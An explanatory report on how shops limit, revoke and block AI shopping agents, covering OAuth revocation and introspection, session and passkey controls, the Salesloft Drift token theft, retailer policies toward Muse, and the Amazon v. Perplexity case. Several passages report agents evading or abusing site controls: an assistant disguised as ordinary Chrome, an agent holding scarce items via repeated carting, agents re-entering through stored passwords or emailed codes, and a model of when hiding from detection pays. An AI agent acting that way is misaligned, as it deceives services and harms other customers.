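Mozilla would instead let many kinds of organisation vouch for people. A VPN company could give each subscriber an endorsement, which the subscriber's browser would exchange for a credential at the shop. The shop learns that an organisation it trusts has vouched for the visitor, but not which one, so it has to start every visitor with the same allowance. In practice, that allowance has to be low enough to suit visitors endorsed by the least careful organisation on the shop's list.

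*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) develops this design and considers agents that use a customer's credential. The shop can't tell from the credential whether the customer or the agent sent a request, and if the agent misbehaves, the customer loses access too. The two would therefore share an allowance, as in the account example, but anonymously. The paper also allows for separate credentials for agents, which would avoid the sharing but reveal to the shop that the visitor is an agent. The design is at an early stage, and the IETF has so far given it a mailing list but not a working group.

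A service that limits agents without identifying them, as Rescorla and Barnes propose, gives up the record of who acted. Suppose the shop receives 3,000 requests for the grinder page in an hour, each with a valid token from a provider that allows 100 per customer. The requests must have used at least 30 customers' allowances. The shop can't tell from the tokens which requests came from the same agent, or whether the same agents return the next day.

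## Revoking the agent without locking out the person

Rate limits don't help much if an agent has started ordering things the customer doesn't want, so someone has to end its access. A good revocation stops the agent from doing anything more in the account without noticeably changing the account holder's own use of it.

How close a shop can come to this depends on how the agent got in.

| How the agent gets in | What the shop can cancel | How the agent could return | What the customer notices |
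|---|---|---|---|
| Its own OAuth grant | The grant and its tokens | Only if the customer approves it again | Nothing |
| A cloud browser with its own session | That session, if the shop can identify it | By logging in again with a stored password | Nothing |
| The customer's own browser session | The shared session | As soon as the customer logs in again | A forced login |
| The customer's password | The password and all sessions | By learning the new password | A new password, and a forced login on every device |

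### Cancelling an OAuth grant

When a customer approves an agent on the shop's login page, the shop's authorization server records an authorization grant. It issues an access token and usually a refresh token, which the agent sends only to the authorization server to get a new access token when the old one expires. A refresh token can last for months, so the customer doesn't have to approve the agent again every hour.

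Cancelling only the access token may therefore achieve very little, because the agent can use its refresh token to get another one within seconds. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, also known as RFC 7009, defined a standard request for cancelling either kind:

```
POST /revoke
Host: login.shop.example
Authorization: Basic [the agent provider's client ID and secret]

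token=[the refresh token]&token_type_hint=refresh_token
```

The server checks the client's credentials, confirms that it issued the token to that client, and then invalidates the token. Every server that follows the standard must be able to cancel refresh tokens, and should be able to cancel access tokens too. When a server that can do both cancels a refresh token, it should also cancel all the access tokens from the same grant. When it cancels an access token, it may leave the refresh token active, so a provider that wants to disconnect its agent should send the refresh token.

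The server reports success even if the token was already invalid, since the token is unusable either way. If the server replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the client must assume that the token still works and may try again later. A provider that ignored this reply could wrongly tell a customer that it had disconnected the agent.

Only the client can make this request, so it doesn't help if the client won't cooperate. The customer never sees the token and has to revoke access through the shop's own settings, typically a page that lists connected apps. RFC 7009 recognises that account holders may revoke grants and that servers may cancel tokens for security reasons, but leaves the method to each service. Deleting the assistant from a phone revokes access only if the assistant's provider then sends the request.

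### A revoked token that still works

Suppose the agent receives an access token at 14:00 that is valid for 60 minutes, and the customer revokes the grant at 14:10. The authorization server will issue no more tokens under that grant, but the agent may still be able to use the one it has until 15:00.

Revoking an agent's access may not stop it immediately, because many access tokens are self-contained. The shop's API checks the issuer's signature and the expiry time in the token without contacting the authorization server. Revoking the grant changes neither, so if a customer revokes it 10 minutes into a token's 60-minute life, the API goes on accepting the agent's orders for another 50 minutes. If customers revoke at random moments in a token's life, the average delay is 30 minutes.

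Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* warns that Azure DevOps, the company's service for software teams, can take up to an hour to respond when a user's account is deleted, because it waits for the existing token to expire. The UK's Ministry of Justice won't extend the one-hour lifetime of its staff's tokens for this reason. According to its *Token Lifetime Policy*, if a thief took a token that lasted 8 hours, the ministry couldn't end the session until the 8 hours had passed.

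A shop can close the gap by having its API ask whether a token is still good. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, standardised this query. The API sends the token to the authorization server, which replies whether it is active and can add details such as its scope. After 14:10, the reply would be:

```
{ "active": false }
```

If the API checks with the authorization server on every request, the agent's next order after revocation fails. This adds traffic, and the API can't check anything while that server is down. An agent that makes 30 requests over three minutes would trigger 30 checks. If the API reuses each answer for a minute, it needs only about three, but a revoked agent may keep working for up to a minute.

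| Method | Longest delay | Extra work for the authorization server |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained token, 60 minutes | 60 minutes | One refresh an hour |
| Self-contained token, 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 12 refreshes an hour |
| Introspection, with answers reused for a minute | 1 minute | About one query a minute while the agent is active |
| Introspection on every request | None | One query per request |

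A shop could let an agent read product pages without checking its token, and use introspection only when the agent places an order or changes an address. A shop that follows UCP has less freedom, because UCP requires it to immediately refuse tokens from a cancelled customer link.

### Sending a message when access ends

With introspection, the API has to keep asking a question whose answer is nearly always the same. Shared security signals work the other way round: the authorization server sends the API a message when something changes. The final version of one standard for such messages, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), dates from August 2025. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP-Spec* (2025) includes a message called "session revoked". For the grinder agent, it might look like this:

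```
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://api.shop.example",
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "complex",
    "user":    { "format": "opaque", "id": "customer-1187" },
    "session": { "format": "opaque", "id": "[the agent's session]" }
  },
  "events": {
    "[address of the standard]/session-revoked": {
      "initiating_entity": "user",
      "event_timestamp": 1796134200
    }
  }
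}
```

The `sub_id` block determines who loses access. It may name a session or list several traits. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP-Spec* (2023), an earlier draft, explains that a message listing several traits applies to every session that matches all of them. This message therefore ends the agent's session and leaves the customer's phone logged in. Without the `session` line, it would apply to all the customer's sessions.

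Microsoft built a system on the same ideas years before the standard was final. Its login service for organisations, Entra ID, exchanges security events directly with services such as email in near real time (Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026)). When an event affects a token, the service rejects the token before it expires and sends the client back to Entra ID, which applies its current rules before issuing another.

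Because these tokens no longer depend on expiry for safety, Microsoft lets them last up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). That is convenient, but it makes delivery of the messages more important. If a token was revoked after 10 minutes but the message never arrived, the token could work for almost 28 hours. Microsoft gives the longer tokens only to software that can respond to early rejection. Graslie points out in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* that Outlook and Teams can, but Office in a web browser can't.

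Microsoft's continuous access evaluation is designed mainly to respond to changes affecting the user. *Resilience with continuous access evaluation* lists five events that trigger it: someone deletes or disables the account, the password changes, the user turns on multi-factor authentication, an administrator revokes a token, or the user's risk level rises. Four of the five concern the user rather than a particular app. But an employer wouldn't want to disable an employee's account just to stop one misbehaving agent.

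Large companies have led adoption of the standard. *Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) lists Google, Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters. Tulshibagwale helped write the specification and works for SGNL, which sells products based on it. A small shop that runs its login page and API on one system may not need the standard's messages, since its API can look up the grant in the shop's own database.

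### Ending a session

To end a cloud agent's session, a customer first has to find it. Many services show customers a list of logged-in devices, where a cloud agent might appear as "Chrome on Linux, Virginia". A customer who picks the wrong entry logs out their own laptop and leaves the agent running. If the agent signs its requests, the service can label the session with the agent provider's name.

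The agent can also log in again after it is cut off if its provider stores the customer's password, as Meta does for Muse users who choose this. The shop will see an ordinary login with the correct password, so the customer also has to delete the stored password or change their password at the shop.

Sending the customer a login code adds another barrier, unless the agent can read the code. An agent with permission to read the customer's email can open messages containing login codes or password-reset links, so the customer may have to cancel that permission too before the shop can keep the agent out.

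Cancelling the cookie that a local agent shares with the customer stops the agent only until the customer logs in again. To stop it effectively, the customer, the agent provider or an employer that manages the computer has to turn it off there. A browser maker could help the shop by running the agent in a separate profile with its own cookies. The customer would log in once for the agent, and the shop could end only that session. But the customer would have to do this for every site, and one attraction of a local agent is that it can use sites where the customer is already logged in.

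Ending a session also doesn't undo what the agent did during it. An agent with a full login might be able to add a second email address to the account, create an API key or register another way to log in. Even if it did so for a harmless reason, such as avoiding login prompts, the new way in would still work after the session ended. The shop can look for such changes in its log, but it can't easily tell the agent's changes from the customer's if the two shared a session. An access token limited to the `checkout` scope avoids the problem because it doesn't permit these changes.

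### Changing the password

A new password stops anyone from logging in with the old one, but it doesn't necessarily end sessions that are already open. Some services end them automatically, and others make it optional. If sessions stay open, an agent that is already logged in can keep working until its session expires. Ending them all forces the customer, and anyone who shares the account, to log in again on every device.

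After a customer changes their password, the agent may get the new one too. If the agent is local, the password manager in the browser it uses may save the new password and fill it in at the next login. A customer who wants to keep using a cloud agent at the shop has to give it the new password, so they can't use a password change to stop one agent while letting another compare grinders. If the customer used the old password elsewhere, they have to change it there too.

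### Device-bound sessions and passkeys

An ordinary session cookie works on any computer. An extension could send the cookie to its provider's servers, and removing the extension would then not end the provider's access. Device-bound sessions prevent this by tying the session to a key that doesn't leave the computer:

1. When the customer logs in, the browser creates a key pair, preferably in the computer's security chip, and sends the shop the public key.
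2. The shop issues a cookie that lasts for only a short time, say 10 minutes.
3. When the cookie expires, the shop sends a random challenge. The browser signs it with the private key and receives a new cookie.

A copied cookie stops working within 10 minutes because the copier can't answer the next challenge. Removing an agent from the computer is therefore a much more reliable way to revoke its access. Microsoft offers a similar protection for tokens. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, it requires device-bound tokens, so an attacker can't use a stolen refresh token to request access tokens.

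Device binding doesn't distinguish the customer from an agent that works in the same browser. The browser answers the challenge whether the customer or the agent made the request, so the shop learns only that the session is still on the customer's computer.

Passkeys protect the login instead of the session. A passkey is a key pair that replaces the password. The shop stores the public key, and the private key is on the customer's device or in a password manager that syncs between devices. To log the customer in, the shop sends a challenge. The customer's device signs the challenge once the customer unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN.

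The customer then has no password to give to an agent, and an agent that loses its session normally needs the customer's help to start another. Passkeys are especially hard for cloud agents to use. A person can log in on a computer with a passkey on their phone, but the two devices must confirm over Bluetooth that they are close together, and a browser in a data centre can't do that. These advantages disappear if the shop still accepts the old password.

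A customer could register a separate passkey for a cloud agent. The shop could then revoke the agent's access by deleting that passkey and ending the sessions the agent had opened, without affecting the customer's own passkey. But while it was logged in, the agent could still do everything the customer can.

Passkeys do little about a local agent because it usually starts work after the customer has logged in, then relies on the session cookie. If a login prompt appears while the agent is working, the customer may well approve it to let the task continue. A shop could ask for the passkey again before every order, which would stop the agent from buying anything alone. But if the shop can't tell the agent from the customer, it would also have to ask when the customer orders by hand.

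### Who can revoke access

The account holder knows best which agents they want. They can use a list of connected apps, like the consent dashboards some banks offer, to cancel one agent and keep the others. However, they may not know that anything is wrong, and the list won't show a local agent that uses their session.

The service can revoke one agent's permission to use one account, for example when its fraud team sees a suspicious order, such as four hundred grinders added to the cart at 3 a.m. This is much milder than suspending the account, because the customer can still log in and shop. The service should tell the customer that it has revoked the agent's access. Otherwise, the customer will probably think the agent has malfunctioned and reconnect it.

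The service can also revoke all of a client's tokens. This would disconnect every customer of `assistant-42`, so it makes sense mainly when the agent provider itself is the problem. ITPro's *Salesforce customers face second third-party incident this year with Gainsight breach* reports that Salesforce, which stores companies' sales and customer records, revoked every active token for Gainsight's apps in November 2025 after detecting unusual activity.

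A service can go further and withdraw a whole type of credential. After attackers broke into Mixpanel, an analytics service, in late November 2026, the company stopped accepting API secrets for exporting and querying data, according to KBY Technologies' *Mixpanel Breach*. The change affected every customer still using those secrets, whatever software they used them with.

The agent provider can stop its agent at many services at once. This mattered in June 2026, when an attacker stole OAuth tokens from Klue, which sells information about business competitors. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which regulates US brokerages, lists nine products that customers had connected to Klue, including Salesforce, Zoom, Google Drive and Slack. Each of those services could cancel only its own tokens. According to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Disables Klue App* (2026), Klue revoked the affected tokens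 and disabled integrations that might be at risk.

Agents are harder to cut off when they use the website instead of an API. The provider can still switch off its own agent, but the service has no registered client to cancel. To end the sessions of all copies of one agent, the service would have to recognise those sessions by signature or fingerprint, and if it mistook a person for the agent, it would log that person out.

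### Every Drift token at once

The theft of tokens from Salesloft shows what revoking a whole client involves. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Companies could connect Drift to Salesforce through OAuth, so Drift's systems held tokens for many companies' Salesforce records.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the theft of Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Google said the attacks then stopped, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted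 by attack spree*.

The number of victims is uncertain. Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop that more than 700 organisations were "potentially impacted", and Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers", but neither is a count of confirmed thefts.

The revocation worked, but it came too late for many victims. Cloudflare (2025), one of them, reports that the attacker entered its Salesforce records on 12 August and copied the text of its support cases on 17 August, in just over three minutes. The tokens remained valid until 20 August. Introspection on every request would not have helped, because it would have correctly reported the tokens as active until then.

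Salesloft told its partners that all genuine Drift traffic should come from a published list of IP addresses. The attacker used rented servers and the anonymity network Tor, so a service that accepted Drift's tokens only from the listed addresses would have refused those requests.

Revoking the tokens also didn't prevent Drift from getting new ones. Salesloft immediately asked its customers' administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, although the later investigation dated the intrusion as lasting until 5 September. Any customer who reconnected promptly gave a new token to a system that investigators had not yet cleared. The companies then took broader measures:

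| Date in 2025 | Action | Legitimate use affected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all Drift tokens | Drift's link to Salesforce, until each customer reconnects |
| 28 August, 04:09 UTC | Salesforce disables Drift's connection | The same link, with no way to reconnect |
| 28 August | Google revokes tokens for Drift Email | Drift's link to Google Workspace |
| 28 August, later | Salesforce disables all Salesloft apps | Data exchange between Salesforce and Salesloft's main product |
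| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline | The chat agent on customers' websites and all other Drift features |
| 7 September | Salesforce restores Salesloft's apps, except Drift | |
| 16 September | Salesloft brings Drift back online, with some connections still to restore | |

Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) gives the times of the company's actions. People could still use Salesforce throughout, so the revocation passed the second half of the test for their own logins. But they lost a tool they had chosen, including at companies whose data the attacker never touched.

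The shutdown of all Salesloft apps is harder to judge. For ten days, salespeople using Salesloft's main product could still make calls and book meetings, but their activity didn't reach Salesforce, and changes to customer records didn't sync between the two systems. Salesloft then had to reconcile the data with each customer before restarting the sync, and Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) lists the incident as resolved only on 29 October. Investigators found no sign that the attacker had done more than look around in Salesloft's main product. Salesforce couldn't have known this on 28 August, so the precaution was reasonable, but it disrupted work for customers who had never used Drift.

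OAuth made the response much easier. Salesloft replaced its centrally managed client keys, which invalidated all the affected tokens. Customers who had connected a service with an API key had to cancel the key themselves at that service.

Customers could also act for themselves. Cloudflare heard about the theft only on 23 August, three days after the tokens had stopped working. It then disabled Drift's user account, removed all Salesloft software and, as a precaution, disconnected every other outside app from its Salesforce records. Customers depend on the service's controls to do this. For nearly six days in August 2026, a fault prevented some Salesforce customers from loading the page for managing connected apps.

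Revoking access could not recover the data that had already left Salesforce. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen support cases and had to replace each one. Legitimate software also keeps copies of the data it has received. While Salesforce was refusing all connections from Salesloft, Salesloft told customers that its AI agents would keep working with the records they already had.

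## Blocking the agent, penalising the account holder

Cancelling a grant or a session ends one agent's use of one account. A shop that recognises an agent can also take milder or harsher steps, from requiring an extra check to closing the customer's account. Nearly all the harm from the harshest steps falls on the customer, who may have done nothing except choose a tool the shop doesn't want.

| Response | What the customer can still do | Who bears most of the cost |
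|---|---|---|
| Challenge the visitor | Everything, after passing a check | Everyone the shop challenges, including people it took for agents |
| Refuse one step, such as checkout | Let the agent fill the cart, then pay by hand | The customer, who spends a minute or two |
| Refuse the agent | Shop by hand | The customer and the agent provider, and the shop if it loses the sale |
| Warn the account holder | Everything, without the agent | The customer, who has to work out which tool caused the warning |
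| Suspend the account | Nothing, until the shop restores it | The customer |

If the shop blocks an agent only at checkout, the agent can still compare coffee grinders and fill the cart, and the customer finishes the order with a couple of clicks. The shop can do this without detecting the agent, by asking every customer to confirm orders on their phone. If it blocks the agent altogether, the customer also has to compare the grinders. If it suspends the customer's account, the customer may also lose access to past orders, a gift-card balance and the returns page for a grinder that arrived broken, while the agent provider loses one user at one shop.

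### Amazon and Muse

Blocks became common in the autumn of 2026, as agents did. According to *No Shirt, No Shoes, No Service for Bots* (Tunguz, 2026), agent traffic grew eightfold between August and October. Amazon's block is the best known.

Amazon asked Meta to leave Amazon's store out of Muse, but Meta declined, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, 12 days after Muse launched. A customer who sent Muse to the store then got a pop-up message that the AI wasn't authorised to use it.

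Amazon objected that Muse entered its store without disclosing that it was an agent or which company ran it, and that it captured customers' login details. Meta had said that passwords go into secure storage that Muse's AI never accesses. Both accounts could be true, though TechSpot finds them partly contradictory. Meta's servers can store a password without passing it to the language model, and Amazon may object to Meta storing it at all.

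Meta responded to the blocks by saying that turning away a personal agent means turning away the customer behind it, according to Neely's (2026) summary in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*. But the customer can still shop at Amazon by hand, so the block restricts only their choice of tool.

Muse isn't the only agent affected. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes a report by The Verge that users of xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and an agent from a company called Instinct found that these agents couldn't use Amazon. Amazon had earlier threatened Perplexity over Comet and then sued. An agent provider therefore has little reason to expect that identifying its agent would be enough for Amazon to let it shop. Amazon asks agents to identify themselves and also to accept its decision about whether they may take part.

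### Rules at eBay, Williams-Sonoma and Yelp

eBay wrote its rule before it enforced it against Muse. Since 20 February 2026, its user agreement has prohibited "buy-for-me agents" and bots driven by language models that place orders without human review. Muse could still browse, and one person used it for several weeks to compile a daily digest of watches for sale, with prices and notes on their condition. Then it stopped working, as Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse*, recounts. The customer learned this from Muse, which reported that eBay had blocked it.

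eBay's spokesperson, Sybille St. Arromand, later said that the restrictions weren't a blanket ban. eBay permits AI search and some navigation with an agent's help, and blocks unauthorised scraping, including collection of data for training models. The company didn't explain which of these Muse had been doing. A person collecting watch listings for their own use would have no way to tell from eBay's statement whether they had broken a rule, or what to change.

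The block also led Muse, in some of The Verge's tests, to send users to other websites that mirrored eBay's listings. A copied listing may be out of date or fraudulent, and eBay has no control over what customers see on those sites. As of 12 November, Muse's access to eBay itself was inconsistent.

Williams-Sonoma, which sells cookware and furniture, went further in its terms. In October it emailed customers new terms that forbid them to let any agent, assistant or bot use their accounts or buy for them without the company's written permission. KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026) reports that the company reserves the right to block a third party even if the customer has "purported to authorize" it. Any automated tool that uses the sites must identify itself as automated. Customers are responsible for all activity on their accounts, whether or not they authorised it.

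These rules treat the customer unevenly, because the customer's consent does not give an agent any right to use the service, yet the customer is responsible for whatever the agent does there. The company did email customers about the new terms before taking any action, which gave them a chance to stop using an agent.

Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, told TechCrunch in October that it allows only agents whose providers pay for its data licensing programme. Neely calls this "a price list, not a principle". Yelp has a reasonable case for charging, since an agent can read fifty reviews and report the three best restaurants to someone who never opens Yelp. But a fee set for large companies would exclude a person who runs their own agent, even if that agent reads no more pages than its owner would.

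Airlines have blocked agents too. Tunguz lists United Airlines with Amazon among the companies that stop agents at checkout. The Verge reported that Delta Air Lines was preventing agents from booking tickets, although it isn't clear whether Delta did this deliberately or its general bot defences blocked them. Some banks have also kept agents out of customers' accounts.

### Admission by agreement

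Other companies allow agents under certain conditions. On 21 October, Walmart announced that it would admit outside agents. According to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026), each agent gets a separate profile within the customer's account, and the customer sets its spending limit.

With a separate profile instead of a borrowed login, Walmart can record which orders came from the agent and could close the agent's access without logging the customer out. The spending limit gives the shop the one part of the instruction that an ordinary checkout message leaves out. If a customer set it at $80, Walmart could refuse the $85 order for a grinder with express delivery.

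Meta partnered with Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy and others instead of fighting Amazon, so Muse's users could shop elsewhere. Walmart had more to gain from an agreement than a smaller shop might. An agent provider without Meta's resources would find it much harder to negotiate with each chain. A common set of published conditions, open to any agent that met them, would be fairer to small providers.

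Retailers also differ in which steps they hand over to agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that QVC, a television and online retailer, lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry, which owns fashion brands, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. When a shopper chooses a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini, Walmart's own assistant, Sparky, takes over the basket.

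Shopify, which had welcomed Muse, opened a catalogue of a billion listings so that shoppers could set up agents to buy for them. Target lets agents browse in some cases and blocks them in others, so customers have to find out by trial and error what they are allowed to delegate.

### Blocks that nobody intended

Parvez (2026), in *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web*, distinguishes sites that block agents deliberately from those whose defences misclassify agents as scrapers. Scrapers copy large amounts of data and usually buy nothing, so a shop might want to block them without also blocking customers' agents.

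Users told The Verge that their agents had lost access to the websites of Cars.com and Amtrak, the US passenger railway. Each company may have quietly decided to block agents, or its bot filter may have changed. The agent sees much the same failure either way. It may retry, which makes it look more like a scraper, or tell the customer that the site is down.

A company can also block agents through a setting it never chose. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* (2026) reports that in September 2026, Cloudflare began blocking AI agents by default on pages that carry advertising, while still admitting search crawlers. A coffee grinder review site funded by advertising may want this. But a site that earns a commission on each grinder sold would lose money, and might not notice for months because its sales figures don't show lost visits.

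Sites can easily remedy this by stating on the refusal page that they don't accept agents, or that they suspect scraping, and by giving an address for complaints. Amazon's pop-up states that the site doesn't accept agents, so customers at least know that the refusal was deliberate and that trying again is pointless.

Some behaviour by agents does justify intervention. In October, The Verge found that someone could use Muse to hold items at The RealReal, a consignment shop for secondhand designer goods, by repeatedly adding them to a cart. Such shops often have only one of each item, so other customers couldn't buy it while it was held. The RealReal updated its bot defences after the report. A limit on how long or how often one account may hold an item would solve the problem whether a person or an agent was responsible, and would still let agents shop normally.

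### Accounts suspended over a tool

Reports of the blocks on Muse describe customers losing access to the tool but not to their Amazon or eBay accounts. However, both companies' terms allow them to close accounts, and other services have penalised people for the software they used.

In January 2015, WhatsApp locked people out for 24 hours for using WhatsApp Plus, an unofficial version of its messaging app. WhatsApp said it couldn't guarantee that WhatsApp Plus was safe and that it might pass on private information. A notice on the locked phone showed the time remaining, and users could get back in by installing the official app. They didn't need to appeal, because they knew the cause, the length of the penalty and how to avoid another one.

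AI companies have made similar decisions about their own services. In January 2026, Anthropic stopped outside programs from using the login that comes with a Claude subscription. Its abuse filters had also automatically banned some subscribers for using such programs. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, acknowledged that these bans were a mistake and said the company was reversing them.

A month later, Google cut off subscribers who had used their logins for its coding tool, Antigravity, with the agent OpenClaw. Users complained they had received no warning, and some were paying about $250 a month. Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, said the extra traffic had badly degraded the service for others. Mohan also conceded that some users hadn't known they were breaking the terms, and promised them a way to return.

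Google had a capacity problem and could identify the accounts responsible. But a rate limit on each account would also have protected other users, and a warning would probably have been enough for people who didn't know the rule. WhatsApp's penalty shows that a service can enforce such a rule against millions of people and still tell them what they did wrong.

Suspension is riskier for a shop that detects agents by fingerprint, because most of the accounts it flags could belong to people who shop by hand. Someone who has never used an agent can't comply with a notice to stop using one. That customer needs a human reviewer and some explanation of the evidence, which the shop may not want to give in case it helps agents avoid detection. A shop that won't disclose its evidence should use a penalty light enough not to need an appeal, such as asking for confirmation at checkout.

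### When identifying itself pays an agent

All these responses affect whether an agent provider chooses to announce its agent. Suppose that access to a shop is worth V to the provider, and that a declared agent has a chance a of admission. An undeclared agent gets in unless the shop catches it, which happens with chance d, and the provider then loses a further amount L. Declaring is worth aV on average and hiding is worth (1 − d)V − dL, so declaring pays when:

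```
aV > (1 − d)V − dL
```

In an example with invented numbers, a is 0.3 and L is half of V. Declaring is then worth 0.3V. If the shop catches 40% of undeclared agents, hiding is worth 0.6V − 0.2V = 0.4V, which is more than declaring. If it catches 50%, hiding is worth only 0.5V − 0.25V = 0.25V, so declaring is better.

Rearranging the formula gives the detection rate at which the two choices are equally good:

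```
        (1 − a) × V
d  =  ---------------
           V + L
```

| Chance that a declared agent gets in | Loss when caught | Declaring pays if the shop catches more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5V | 67% |
| 0.3 | 0.5V | 47% |
| 0.6 | 0.5V | 27% |
| 0.3 | 2V | 23% |

The top row shows a shop that refuses every outside agent. Providers would have no reason to obey its rule that agents must identify themselves until it caught two thirds of undeclared agents. Even then, a provider would do best to stay away, since a declared agent gains nothing. Williams-Sonoma also requires automated tools to identify themselves, and its rule has the same weakness unless the company grants written permission fairly often.

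Doubling the chance that the shop admits a declared agent, from 0.3 to 0.6, has nearly the same effect on the threshold as quadrupling the penalty. But a heavier penalty also harms customers whom the shop has mistaken for agents, whereas admitting more declared agents does not.

The formula assumes that the provider bears the whole of L, but a suspension falls mainly on the customer. If the provider bears only 0.1V of the loss and the customer bears the rest, the threshold for a = 0.3 rises from 47% to 64%. Suspending customers is therefore a weak way to make providers honest, unless enough customers leave that the provider loses too. If a service refuses all of a provider's agents, the loss falls on the company that decides whether to declare them.

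The calculation treats access as a single event, but most agents return. If a shop catches an undeclared agent on 10% of visits, and each visit is an independent test, the shop has a 65% chance of catching it at least once in ten visits. Even a poor detector could deter an assistant that orders groceries every week from hiding, though it would have much less effect on an agent that buys one grinder and never returns.

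The value of a also varies with the task. In the test by Chen and colleagues, about a fifth of popular sites refused a client only because it used an OpenAI name, so a might be about 0.8 for reading public pages. If L is still half of V, an agent would then do better to declare itself once a site caught 13% of the agents that hid. For buying at Amazon, a is close to zero.

### The complaint about rivals

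Many of the companies that refuse outside agents have assistants of their own. Amazon has built one for its store, and Williams-Sonoma's new terms leave Olive, its "AI Sous Chef", as the only agent on its site. eBay is adding AI for search and recommendations. Critics complain that these companies present their control over access as a safety measure but use it to keep out rivals, leaving customers with the shop's assistant or none. A shop has little reason to let its assistant mention that another shop sells the same grinder for $10 less.

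Advertising gives shops a strong motive to block agents. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expects online sellers to split, with companies such as Amazon trying to keep human attention so they can sell it to advertisers and pitch add-on purchases. Amazon took in $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) observes that agents are less likely than people to be drawn to online advertising in general. For example, an agent looking for the best grinder under $80 is less likely than a person to be drawn to a sponsored one.

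Tunguz, a venture investor, estimates that advertising and extras such as seat upgrades, travel insurance and warranties account for 12% to 20% of revenue and 100% to 127% of operating profit at companies like these. A share above 100% is possible if the rest of the business loses money, or if the estimate counts income from the extras without subtracting their costs. Either way, a shop that sells through agents at its current prices could lose much of its profit even if it sold just as many grinders.

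Safety is the strongest of the three arguments in the shops' reply. A company that stores customers' passwords is an attractive target for thieves, and Amazon would have to deal with the fraud after a breach. However, this supports giving agents their own credentials, as Walmart plans to do, more than it supports blocking all agents.

eBay also defends customer experience, saying it wants to maintain the service that buyers and sellers expect from start to finish. The RealReal's problem with held items shows how one customer's agent can spoil the site for others. But where the only person affected is the customer who chose the agent, that customer is better placed than the shop to judge whether the experience is good enough.

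The advertising argument depends on how a site makes money. A free review site earns money from a visit only through advertising, so an agent that reads its pages and skips the adverts takes something without paying for it. A shop still makes a sale. It may have set its prices expecting advertising income as well, but if agents reduced that income, it could raise its prices or charge agents a fee. This would be more open than citing security, and customers could decide whether using an agent was worth the price.

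Amazon's own conduct weakens its appeal to consent. Since April 2025 it has offered Buy for Me, an app feature that buys products from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers. In January 2026, several small shops complained that Amazon had included their products without asking. Amazon answered that any business could opt out. Meta could offer Amazon the same choice, but it did worse by declining Amazon's request to be left out. A consistent rule would require both companies either to ask first or to stop when a shop objects.

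Excluding agents harms customers more when they can't easily shop elsewhere. According to PYMNTS, about 61 million US consumers start their shopping research with AI, yet 59.7% of the most recent purchases made with AI's help still ended on Amazon's own website. Amazon can therefore refuse outside agents and keep many of the sales, whereas a small shop that did so might disappear from the agents' suggestions. Amazon's refusal also restricts customers more than the same refusal by a shop with many competitors.

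A shop could answer much of the complaint by publishing its conditions for admitting agents and applying them to its own assistant too. If the shop required a separate credential, a spending limit and a contact for complaints, an agent provider could meet those conditions or explain to its customers why it wouldn't. Walmart's terms come closest to this among the large retailers, although Walmart still decides which agents to approve.

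## What a court allowed: Amazon v. Perplexity

Besides blocking an agent, a shop can ask a court to order the agent's provider to keep off its site. Amazon sought such an order against Perplexity. In August 2026 a US appeals court held that Perplexity probably hadn't broken the anti-hacking laws Amazon relied on, because the customer, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. The ruling doesn't require Amazon to admit the agent, and it depends on details of Perplexity's design that many other agents don't share.

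### From the first warning to the amended complaint

The dispute began before Comet came out. According to Amazon, as reported in Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by Perplexity's agents, but Perplexity later resumed it with an assistant that looked like an ordinary copy of Chrome.

Amazon also told Perplexity before Comet's release that it wouldn't authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store, according to Ropes & Gray. Perplexity released the browser anyway and refused to label the assistant in its user-agent string. Amazon tried to block the assistant and sent a cease-and-desist letter. When neither worked, it sued in federal court in California in November 2025.

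On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports that the order barred the assistant from Amazon's store and required Perplexity to destroy the data that Comet had obtained there. The order never took effect because the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to start (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

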